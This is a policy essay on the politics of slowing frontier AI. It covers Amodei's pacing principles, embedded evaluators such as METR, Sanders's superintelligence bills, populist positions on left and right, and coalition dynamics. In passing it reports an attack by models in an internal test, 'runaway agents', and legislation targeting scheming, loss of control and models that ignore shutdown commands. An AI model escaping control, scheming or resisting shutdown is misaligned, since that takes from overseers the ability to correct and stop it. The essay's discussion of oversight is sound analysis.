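Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Holding back a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from models in an internal test.

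In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company laptops and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

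The arrangement is a real change because METR can now use internal evidence to contradict the company in public. But Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. The companies also still choose their own evaluators, whereas banks don't choose their supervisors, although Anthropic compares the scheme with bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents.

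On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo* describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block the release, training or internal use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
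- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

This plan gives regulators far more power than any of the three state laws on frontier models. It also partly addresses an earlier complaint from Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, that Amodei's June proposals didn't restrict the development of powerful AI.

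MIRI's draft treaty is based on a ceiling on computing power, but Amodei prefers capability thresholds. These are a better measure of danger, because an efficient small model can be more dangerous than an inefficient large one. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, whereas inspectors can stop an oversized training run on its first day. Amodei doesn't propose values for his thresholds and would let an expert agency set them.

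Anthropic also voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. METR's staff are better placed to check than anyone else outside the company, if they are allowed to see the plans and publish what they find.

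Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that audits would be very effective. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company determined to evade the rules could write a risk report that met every formal requirement but revealed little. He also thinks the laboratories have already fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, because they have valuable secrets to protect.

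### Building it safely or not building it

In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, described a split in the AI safety community between people who would build superintelligence safely, usually because they think somebody will build it anyway, and people who would not build it. The same month his institute published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures.

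P(doom) explains some of this split, since Soares expects disaster and refuses to build. But Amodei runs one of the companies building AI, and his figure of 25% matches the median answer to the summit organisers' differently worded question. He thinks the risk depends heavily on who builds AI and how. Suppose the risk would be 50% if a careless company reached superintelligence first and 20% if a careful one did. If somebody is certain to build it, the careful company lowers the risk by 30 percentage points by getting there first. If every country could agree to stop, even the careful company would be adding most of its 20%. Two people could accept all these numbers and still join different camps because they disagree about whether an agreement is possible.

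Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, which are separate objections. Mowshowitz wants him to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant party joined. A reliable treaty could win over someone who said yes, since that person would be building AI only because the others won't stop, but someone who said no would still want to build.

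Employers also seem to matter. By one estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the July letter on its first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. People in either camp could sign it, though, and Carroll's comment shows that OpenAI employs at least one person open to an indefinite ban. People also choose employers that suit their beliefs. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought the industry was gambling with people's lives, and others who agree may never apply. A survey of lab staff would therefore understate how many specialists oppose building superintelligence, even if working at a lab never changed anyone's mind.

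Not everyone fits one camp. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira called Anthropic hypocritical for building what it fears. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that the company was well placed to handle the problem, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

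Party politics explains the least. The ban's signatories included well-known figures from both left and right, and the case for building first does not depend on views about taxes or welfare.

### How apolitical is this?

Political values seem to influence alignment researchers' support for slowing AI, so it is hard to call their position purely technical. Berg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict these researchers' opinions from their personality and moral values. The most useful predictor of support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI was how much a researcher valued liberty, which the questionnaire measured partly through opposition to government control. The published result doesn't show whether researchers who valued liberty were more or less likely to support a slowdown, and the ranking of predictors could also change in another sample.

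Their proposals also contain political decisions. A test might show that a model helps an amateur with 40% of the steps in making a pathogen, but it can't show whether 40% is too much. Whoever chooses the evaluator decides whose judgement counts, and anyone who can order a stop has power over a very valuable industry. Schulman and Amodei disagree about how far the government should lead, much as libertarians and liberals do.

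Many laboratory staff also have money at stake because they own shares in their employers. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of frightening people to capture its regulators. Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, but sincere people can still prefer the remedy that costs them least. Slowing down together would cost each company less than slowing down alone, and a permanent ban could make its shares nearly worthless. The staff's enthusiasm for pacing is therefore weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone with no financial stake, although an independent expert could also conclude that companies need to slow down together.

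Specialists can answer that avoiding party ties is still useful because both parties will then listen to them. Recent history supports this, since the party more worried about AI changed between 2021 and 2026, and experts tied to either one might have lost an audience when the other needed advice. The results so far are mixed. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay, but he signed the voluntary accord with six technology companies before the month ended.

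Avoiding party politics also doesn't change who works in the field. Berg and colleagues warned that the near absence of conservatives among alignment researchers could cause problems like those in academia, especially as policy work becomes a larger part of the job. Republican legislators may reasonably wonder whether a group with so few Republicans has considered their objections. Specialists could reassure them by publishing what a model can do separately from their opinion of how much of that is acceptable, and by leaving the second question to elected officials.

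## Populists of the left and right: limits on corporate power

Populists doubt that many elected officials will act on a specialist's accurate test result against the wishes of a very rich company, so they want to weaken the companies first. In *AI Factions*, a guide to the groups in American AI politics, Kate Gage writes that left-wing populists start from who has power, while the other factions start from what AI is. In her account, most people are open to the technology but not to the concentrated wealth, corruption and climate damage that come with it.

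Populists object to AI because of lost jobs, higher electricity bills, surveillance and chatbots that harm children, as well as the risk of extinction. A libertarian will count an unbuilt data centre and a company's lost profits among the harms of a rule, whereas a populist may count both as benefits. A populist who thinks extinction is a fantasy can therefore vote for the same ban as Nate Soares, who wants one to prevent extinction.

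That makes support easier both to win and to lose. Suppose the AI companies offered to build their own power stations and pay generously for every job they eliminated. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% would still want a halt, but someone who objected to electricity bills and layoffs might be satisfied.

### Sanders's three bills

Bernie Sanders proposed three federal bills in 2026, each aimed at a different source of the industry's power.

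| Bill | Date | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 25 March | No new data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | 18 June | Public ownership of half of the largest AI companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Greg Casar | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new department has set rules |

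The March bill combines warnings of catastrophe with economic complaints from its first page. As *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows, the findings begin with Elon Musk, whose fortune the drafters put at $826.6 billion, and quote him on robots replacing all jobs and on "summoning the demon". They also quote Dario Amodei on the loss of entry-level office work and on humanity's "almost unimaginable power". Congress could end the moratorium only with a law that made AI "safe and effective", shared out its economic gains and stopped it from raising utility prices. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Shakeel Hashim objected that the sponsors never defined "safe" or "effective" and said nothing about reaching a treaty. He considered the bill's export restrictions, which are meant to stop development from moving abroad, a stopgap.

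The wealth fund, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, answers the question of control most directly, but it is in some tension with a pause on AI development. If the public owned half of the largest AI companies, every voter would have a financial interest in their growth, and a government that halted development would reduce the value of its own fund.

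The September bill is much closer to what people who fear extinction have asked for. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence changed between Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

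| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with humans | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds them across most domains |
| Systems someone could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Dangerous ability | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

A system meets either definition if it passes the test of comparison with humans or the test of dangerous ability. The earlier wording might have covered models already on sale, since a model would only need to match people over a broad range of tasks. The later wording is less open to that objection, but officials would still have to decide which domains count and whether "human" means an average person or an expert. The dangerous-ability test has the same problem as Amodei's capability thresholds, because someone must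 judge in advance what a system could do to humanity.

The pause is meant to cover that uncertainty. Developers would have to stop work on the most advanced systems until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence writes its rules, and would then need federal approval to deploy those systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command. Casar stressed to reporters that the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

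People who broke the law could spend 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as dissolving the firm and cancelling its charter. That penalty is at least proportionate to the incentive, since few ordinary penalties would deter a company that expected superintelligence to make it the richest in history.

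The summary of the September bill has no provisions on jobs or electricity, but the sponsors' politics show in how they promote it. Casar wants Democrats to become "AI populists" and side with workers who expect AI to turn a few billionaires into trillionaires, as Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*. Some of the bill's supporters are specialists with no obvious interest in that argument. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill because he thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

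The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, which improves the bill's prospects there, but Donald Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

### Taxing AI use

Gage also describes a "token tax" as an emerging idea among left-wing populists with inside influence. AI companies measure, and usually price, their models' input and output in tokens, which are small chunks of text. At a hypothetical tax rate of $1 per million tokens, an office that used 50 million tokens a month would pay $50 a month. Gage says the tax is meant less to raise money than to pressure the companies into negotiating.

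Whether such a tax had any effect on catastrophic risk would depend on its details. A tax on tokens sold to customers would make AI slightly less profitable and might save some jobs, but it would exempt a company's internal use of its best model to design the next one, which is the use Amodei fears most. If the tax also covered internal use, the companies automating their own research might pay the most.

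### A campaign manager's case for fighting the companies

On 14 November 2026 the manager of Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York put the populist argument to LessWrong's readers. themayadecline (2026), in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, calls AI safety "a campaign to put significant checks on corporate power". The author now advises Guardrails Alliance, which Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, describes as a political fund backed by technology workers and unions. The reasoning is roughly this:

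1. Any rule that greatly reduces existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also greatly reduce the companies' profits.
2. The companies will therefore resist it, including Anthropic, which now has shareholders to satisfy.
3. Advocates can't rely on the companies and need political power of their own.
4. The populist left and the labour movement have long experience of winning fights against large companies, with a message most voters like.

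The first step is sound for a ban but weaker for a slowdown that binds every company, because that could protect the leaders from new competitors. The reverse does not follow, since many rules that cut profits do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, and some could increase it. Splitting a large AI company into three, for example, would reduce its power but add two competitors to the race.

The author also supports rules on lesser harms, arguing that denying people health benefits or replacing their jobs without compensation weakens society's ability to withstand a catastrophe. That may be true, but such rules protect against catastrophe much less directly than stopping a dangerous training run would. Mamdani's measures are of this less direct kind. He has banned AI from elementary and middle schools and stopped its use to generate pictures for property listings, according to TechRadar's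 *Nothing has to be*.

### The populist right

Casar complains that the law regulates advanced AI less than a food truck. Ten months earlier, Steve Bannon had made nearly the same joke about opening a nail salon, in Real America's Voice's *BANNON ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025). Bannon shares the left's suspicion of the companies and extends it to their requests for regulation. He told NPR, in *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), that new rules could give the largest laboratories a "moat" against competitors while they moved their financial risk onto the public. Fear of regulatory capture leads many libertarians to oppose a new agency, but Bannon still wants one, possibly modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission, with executive orders to fill the gap until Congress acts.

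Much of his case is religious. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that in June 2025 he accused AI's leaders of pursuing money, power and "eternal life" because they reject the beliefs of the Judeo-Christian West. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, another prominent figure in Trump's movement told Woolf that the industry was engaged in one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". This kind of objection does not depend on p(doom). Someone who thinks that creating superintelligence usurps God's role would still want it stopped even if researchers proved they could make it perfectly obedient, whereas that proof would relieve most people who fear extinction.

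Speakers at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025 objected to mass unemployment, sexualised chatbots, pupils who no longer learn to think, the suppression of conservative opinions online, and technology executives with no loyalty to the country. They also condemned transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, as an insult to human dignity. They raised the destruction of humanity too, but many of their objections would apply even to a perfectly safe AI system.

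Elected Republicans are often persuaded most by concerns about children. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who spent more than 20 years as a teacher and school counsellor, told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". She wants Texas to keep regulation light so that companies can innovate, but she opposed an attempt by Trump's allies to suspend state AI laws in 2025 because it would have undone a new Texas law protecting children.

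Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri puts the loss of paid work "at the top of the list" of AI's dangers, and says his constituents are very worried about electricity bills. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that Hawley and Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat, proposed a law to track job losses from AI. Hawley also introduced the GUARD Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would keep AI companions away from minors.

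Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would address dangerous systems directly by setting up federal testing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the three state laws. According to Congress Docket, the incidents it covers include loss of control, scheming by a model, and serious damage to civil liberties or markets. Loss of control and scheming are typical concerns of alignment researchers, and only the damage to civil liberties or markets is a distinctly populist concern.

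Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee is closer to the usual conservative pattern. Her office's draft "TRUMP AMERICA AI Act" would give chatbot developers a duty of care towards users and require companies to report AI's effects on jobs. It would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. None of these three provisions limits how powerful a model may become.

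### A conservative case without a slowdown

AE Studio, the company that surveyed alignment researchers in 2024, spent months that year presenting a very different argument to Republican lawmakers. Its essay *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published after Trump's election victory that November, appeals to national strength and to the conservative wish to preserve what earlier generations built. AE Studio argues that an AI system that escapes human control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese system would, so the United States has to be first to build AI that stays under its control.

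Populists want limits on corporate power, while the company wants government funding for a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with light regulation and no requirement to slow down or stop publishing models. Its impression from meetings with lawmakers was that they were often alarmed once they understood how little engineers know about what happens inside a model, and that some began proposing solutions themselves. The company admits that it does the kind of neglected research it wants the government to fund.

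The plan depends on the size of the alignment tax, researchers' term for the performance or speed that developers give up to make a system safe. AE Studio expected the new government to reject a significant alignment tax, and hoped for methods that would make models both safer and more capable. If researchers find such methods, companies will adopt them willingly, without a political fight. If safety requires a large sacrifice, the plan can't make companies accept it, whereas a pause or a ban would apply in either case.

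The essay is about Republicans, but it addresses lawmakers and defence planners rather than Bannon's audience. It tries to interest them in winning a technological race that many of the party's populists think is already taking away their jobs and their children's attention.

### Where left and right differ

| Issue | Left-wing populists | Right-wing populists |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Sanders and Casar would ban it permanently | Bannon signed a 2025 petition for a ban; Hawley would test advanced models |
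| Other advanced models | Pause until federal rules exist | Bannon wants rules without halting American development |
| Data centres | National moratorium | Anger over electricity bills and local control |
| Lost jobs | Redistribution and public ownership | Reporting of job losses; hostility to a basic income |
| Children | Bans on AI in some schools | State protections and duties for chatbot companies |
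| Other countries | Agreements and export controls | Cutting China off from American technology |
| Unions | A source of money and organisation | Usually a Democratic ally, with exceptions |

Bannon's positions on superintelligence and American AI development are compatible only if someone can separate the two. He signed the petition described in Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), but he also sees "real upsides" in AI. The September bill would separate them by stopping advanced work until the rules were ready, which is further than he told NPR he wanted to go.

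The two sides agree that job losses are a problem but reject each other's answers on income support. Sanders wants the profits of automation to go to the public. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who spoke at the National Conservatism conference, warned that a universal basic income would bring a kind of communism. A conservative who thinks dignity comes from supporting a family through work may see a monthly cheque as part of the harm. Hawley's bill with Warner avoids this dispute because both parties can agree to count lost jobs before they agree on how to help the people who lost them. Mass layoffs would make it harder to postpone the decision about help.

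Unions are a source of division both within the left and between left and right. Gage reports that two unions of teachers and professors, the AFT and the AAUP, fund Guardrails Alliance, while the building trades want the construction jobs that a data-centre moratorium would eliminate. Most Republicans do not want to strengthen any union. Hawley is an exception, having sponsored a bill in 2025 to speed up first union contracts.

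The populists' differing views on China are the largest obstacle to a joint plan. Sanders and Casar would use export controls to support international agreements. Bannon would use them in place of an agreement. He argues that America could shut down Chinese AI "because we give them everything", and could then take its time over regulation. By spring 2026 that was no longer true of chips. Transformer reported that Chinese manufacturers had 41% of their home market and that Nvidia's share had fallen to 55%. Losing American chips would slow China down, but probably for less time than it takes to build a regulatory system.

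Bannon also wants American AI companies to expel their Chinese employees. In a Carnegie Endowment study cited by NPR, 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions years later. Sending such people home would give China some of the expertise that export controls are meant to deny it.

A treaty might still win some support on the right. One reader of AE Studio's essay pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and suggested that Republicans will accept a deal with an enemy if it clearly serves American interests and inspectors can verify it. Advocates who describe an AI treaty as good for humanity may be using the least effective argument for this audience.

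### The votes on data centres

The left and right have had their clearest joint success in local fights over data centres. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states in November 2026. Nearly 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The score overstates how unpopular data centres are, since opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win. But national polls also show majority opposition. In a survey of 1,320 people in summer 2026, 61% of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14% supported one. Gage reports that three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose a nearby data centre. Local resistance blocked or delayed 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

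It is less clear that these people were voting about AI. When more than 100 residents of Howell Township, Michigan, spoke against a proposed data centre in 2025, almost two-thirds mentioned water. Understanding AI considers concerns about water greatly exaggerated, because factories and farms use far more of it than data centres do, but it takes the effect on electricity bills seriously.

Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance sees a broader motive for opposing data centres. She told Holzman in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers* that the people her group studied objected most to those built specifically for AI, and connected them with who makes decisions about their lives. Her organisation wants Democrats to campaign on that message, so she has a reason to interpret their answers that way. Still, people who cared only about water or noise would have no reason to object more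 to AI data centres than to others.

### Do these measures reach the dangerous systems?

A person worried about extinction could fairly object that most populist measures restrict the use of AI but not its development. School bans on chatbots, state laws that make companies protect children from them, and requirements to report job losses do not stop a laboratory from training a system that nobody can control.

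Data-centre measures affect AI development slowly. If one county refuses a data centre, the builder may simply go to the next county. A national moratorium would prevent that, but companies would keep the chips they already have. A company that used a quarter of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers could quadruple its training effort by switching all of them to training. Customers would probably be affected by the shortage first. The moratorium would start to limit the largest training runs after a few years, so it is a real restraint for someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 but almost useless for someone who expects it in 2028.

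This objection doesn't apply to the September bill or Hawley's testing bill, which cover the models themselves, but neither is law. Populists reply that such bills won't pass until their supporters have more power, and that people organise around things they can see. Gage describes surveillance, deepfakes and job losses as legitimate concerns that can also bring people into a larger fight over wealth and power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* observes that protests about future superintelligence, with carefully hedged demands, attract few people. Advocates with a high p(doom) sometimes reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, the aim is to make a pause politically plausible, even if governments eventually choose something else.

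The danger is that the larger partners will decide how to use the power. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that environmental and labour groups have more members and bigger lobbies than groups worried about catastrophe, and will win whenever the two sides' aims conflict. Hashim saw a sign of this at the launch of the March bill, where Sanders talked at length about human extinction but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration raids, deepfakes and the price of electricity. Sanders is 85, and Hashim doubts that she would keep raising the subject of extinction if she took over from him.

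Leicht's *The flood* describes a case in which a safety group may itself have lost sight of the aim. A draft federal law offered what he considers real gains in safety in exchange for preemption of many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety organisation, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over the draft. They linked preemption to murders and school shootings and left out the draft's safety provisions. The group could reasonably have judged that the state laws were worth more than those provisions, but voters learned nothing from the advertisements about the risk that the group mainly exists to reduce.

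Hashim still thinks populism may be the only way to get attention for extinction risk, since the alternatives look even less likely to succeed. Sanders's progress gives that view some support. In March he put catastrophe and utility prices in the same bill, and by September he was proposing to ban superintelligence outright. But his office attributed the urgency to the summer's hacking incidents, so the change may owe more to OpenAI's runaway agents than to the movement against data centres. There is no comparable evidence yet about voters. Understanding AI warns that residents who stop a nearby data centre may then lose interest in AI, and the November ballot questions were only about data centres.

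## How the groups combine and where they divide

None of these groups has enough votes to pass a federal law alone. Residents who oppose a data centre, researchers who fear extinction and unions that fear layoffs all need allies, whose goals usually differ from their own. Whether an alliance lasts depends on what its members have in common. They may want the same measure for different reasons or use the same word with different meanings, or some may stand to profit from a rule that others support on principle.

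### Three kinds of alliance

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, asked how judges who disagree about justice can decide cases together. He answered that they reach incompletely theorised agreements, in which they agree on the result and a narrow reason for it but leave deeper principles unsettled. One of his examples is strict liability, which some people support because they think it is efficient, some because they want a fairer distribution of losses, and others because they think victims have a right to payment.

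Sunstein contrasts this with cases where people agree on a principle but leave its details open. When legislators create an agency, they often agree only that its rules should be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety". Other officials must then decide what those words require, which revives the disagreement the legislators left unresolved.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy, but only as a stopgap for urgent problems where people are far from agreeing on theory. It also warns that a sloppy one may contain no real agreement. Almost anyone can endorse "responsible AI development", for example, because the phrase doesn't commit them to a particular policy.

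The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a group that unites around such a phrase a conflationary alliance. It grows because its members confuse several meanings of a word, and they have a reason to resist a clear definition, which would split them into smaller groups. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), Critch recalls asking about 30 people what they meant by consciousness. He got 17 different answers, and most people were surprised to hear the others. Nearly everyone thought consciousness was valuable, but they valued different things. The interviews were informal and he took few notes, so they are weak evidence about consciousness, but the concept doesn't depend on them. *Conflationary Alliances*, an introduction to his posts on the subject, suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way.

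The economist Bruce Yandle described a third kind of alliance in 1983, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists campaigned to stop shops selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason for the law. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money from the law because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

Marc Andreessen has applied this idea to AI, casting people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. Yandle's own version is broader, as he says that industry and labour both want regulators to protect them from competition and technological change (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). A union that supports limits on AI may be a bootlegger as well as a Baptist, since the limits could save its members' jobs.

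| Alliance | What members share | How they differ | What could divide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorised agreement | A measure | Their reasons for it | A new decision on which their reasons conflict |
| Conflationary alliance | A word or slogan | What they mean by it | A precise definition |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | A rule | Some have a moral aim, others a commercial one | A change that serves one aim and harms the other |

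One way to tell these coalitions apart is to ask each member to draft the law they want. Members of an incompletely theorised agreement will write the same law, even if they give different reasons for it, while members of a conflationary alliance will write different laws. Bootleggers and Baptists may also write the same law, so an observer has to ask who would profit from it too.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

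On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The alliance against the moratorium, which Leicht describes as "almost impossibly broad", included child-safety groups, unions, religious populists and organisations worried about catastrophe.

Opposition to the moratorium is a clear case of an incompletely theorised agreement. A Texan who wanted to save a child-protection law and a Californian who wanted to regulate frontier models could both oppose it without having a view on each other's laws. They could also state their reasons openly without losing an ally.

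The margin overstates the alliance's strength. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Legislators often join the winning side at the end, so the result doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

The dispute over state AI laws continued after the vote. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The alliance could defeat a bill in Congress but had no similar way to stop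 the administration from pressuring individual states.

### Joint statements and a shared stage

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement united its signatories behind a ban on superintelligence until scientists and the public approved. It left open who would enforce the ban and how anyone would know that scientists agreed.

All the signatories can support the ban for now, but their reasons for signing would matter if those conditions were ever met. People who signed out of fear of extinction could then accept the end of the ban, but religious opponents and unions might not.

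The institute also helped coordinate the Pro-Human declaration of March 2026, which has 34 principles under five themes. According to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, the signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the progressive group Public Citizen, Christian organisations, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

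Some of the themes could easily support a conflationary alliance. For example, a libertarian might take "human agency and liberty" to mean freedom from government surveillance, while a union might take it to mean freedom from surveillance by employers. A law against only one kind of surveillance would please one of them and might not interest the other.

But the declaration also contains measures specific enough to count as real agreement. It would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-generated content and make technology executives criminally liable when their products cause serious harm. Both unions have a commercial interest in the labels, which would help audiences choose human work, but that doesn't make the labels a bad idea. None of the three measures directly limits how capable a model may become.

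The institute, best known for warning about extinction, was already spending $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It chose these states partly for AI's economic impact, which it said people there could already feel.

On 15 September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Hindustan Times reports that both warned of technology "oligarchs" and wanted urgent legislation to slow AI down. But they differ on what slowing down means, since Sanders would pause advanced AI and Bannon would not halt American development.

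The event didn't unite the parties in Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the next day, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson, a Republican, had warned that hasty regulation would lose the race with China, and thought the companies should "self-police". Vice-President J.D. Vance moved a little closer to the Assembly's position when he said that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop, but he wanted them to do so voluntarily.

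### Blocking a law and writing one

An alliance against a law is easier to assemble than an alliance for one, because opponents don't have to agree on an alternative. Suppose a bill has six disputed clauses and needs the support of four groups, each with a 90% chance of accepting any given clause. If those chances are independent, all four groups will accept the whole bill only about 8% of the time.

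Real negotiators do better than this example suggests, because they can drop clauses or offer a group something in return, and a bill may pass without every group's support. Still, the example helps explain why an alliance that won 99 votes against the moratorium has not produced a federal law of its own.

Opponents of regulation have the same advantage. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, wrote a bill in 2026 that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the letter doesn't seem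 to have hurt him with Republican voters, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

States have written laws with help from the most likely opponents. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Kern says Anthropic and OpenAI both helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so the industry would object less to a federal law based on them. Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because similar laws in several states could become a national standard before Congress acts.

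These laws only partly fit Yandle's account. Their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, so those companies are not using them to burden small rivals. The companies could still benefit, because a familiar rule costs less to comply with than an unfamiliar one and may discourage legislators from writing a stricter one. Their help therefore made the laws easier to pass but probably also made them weaker.

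### Federal rules in exchange for state laws

The most serious attempt to write a federal law began on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed outside auditors every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

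In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The federal rules and the limit on state laws would then both expire unless Congress renewed them.

For someone who cares only about catastrophe, this could be a good trade, since Illinois is the only state whose law requires outside audits. But a union or a parents' group would give up the chance to pass state laws on model development and get little in return, because the new federal duties mainly concern catastrophes. Even for people worried about catastrophe, three years without new state laws could be harmful if Congress failed to respond to an unforeseen danger.

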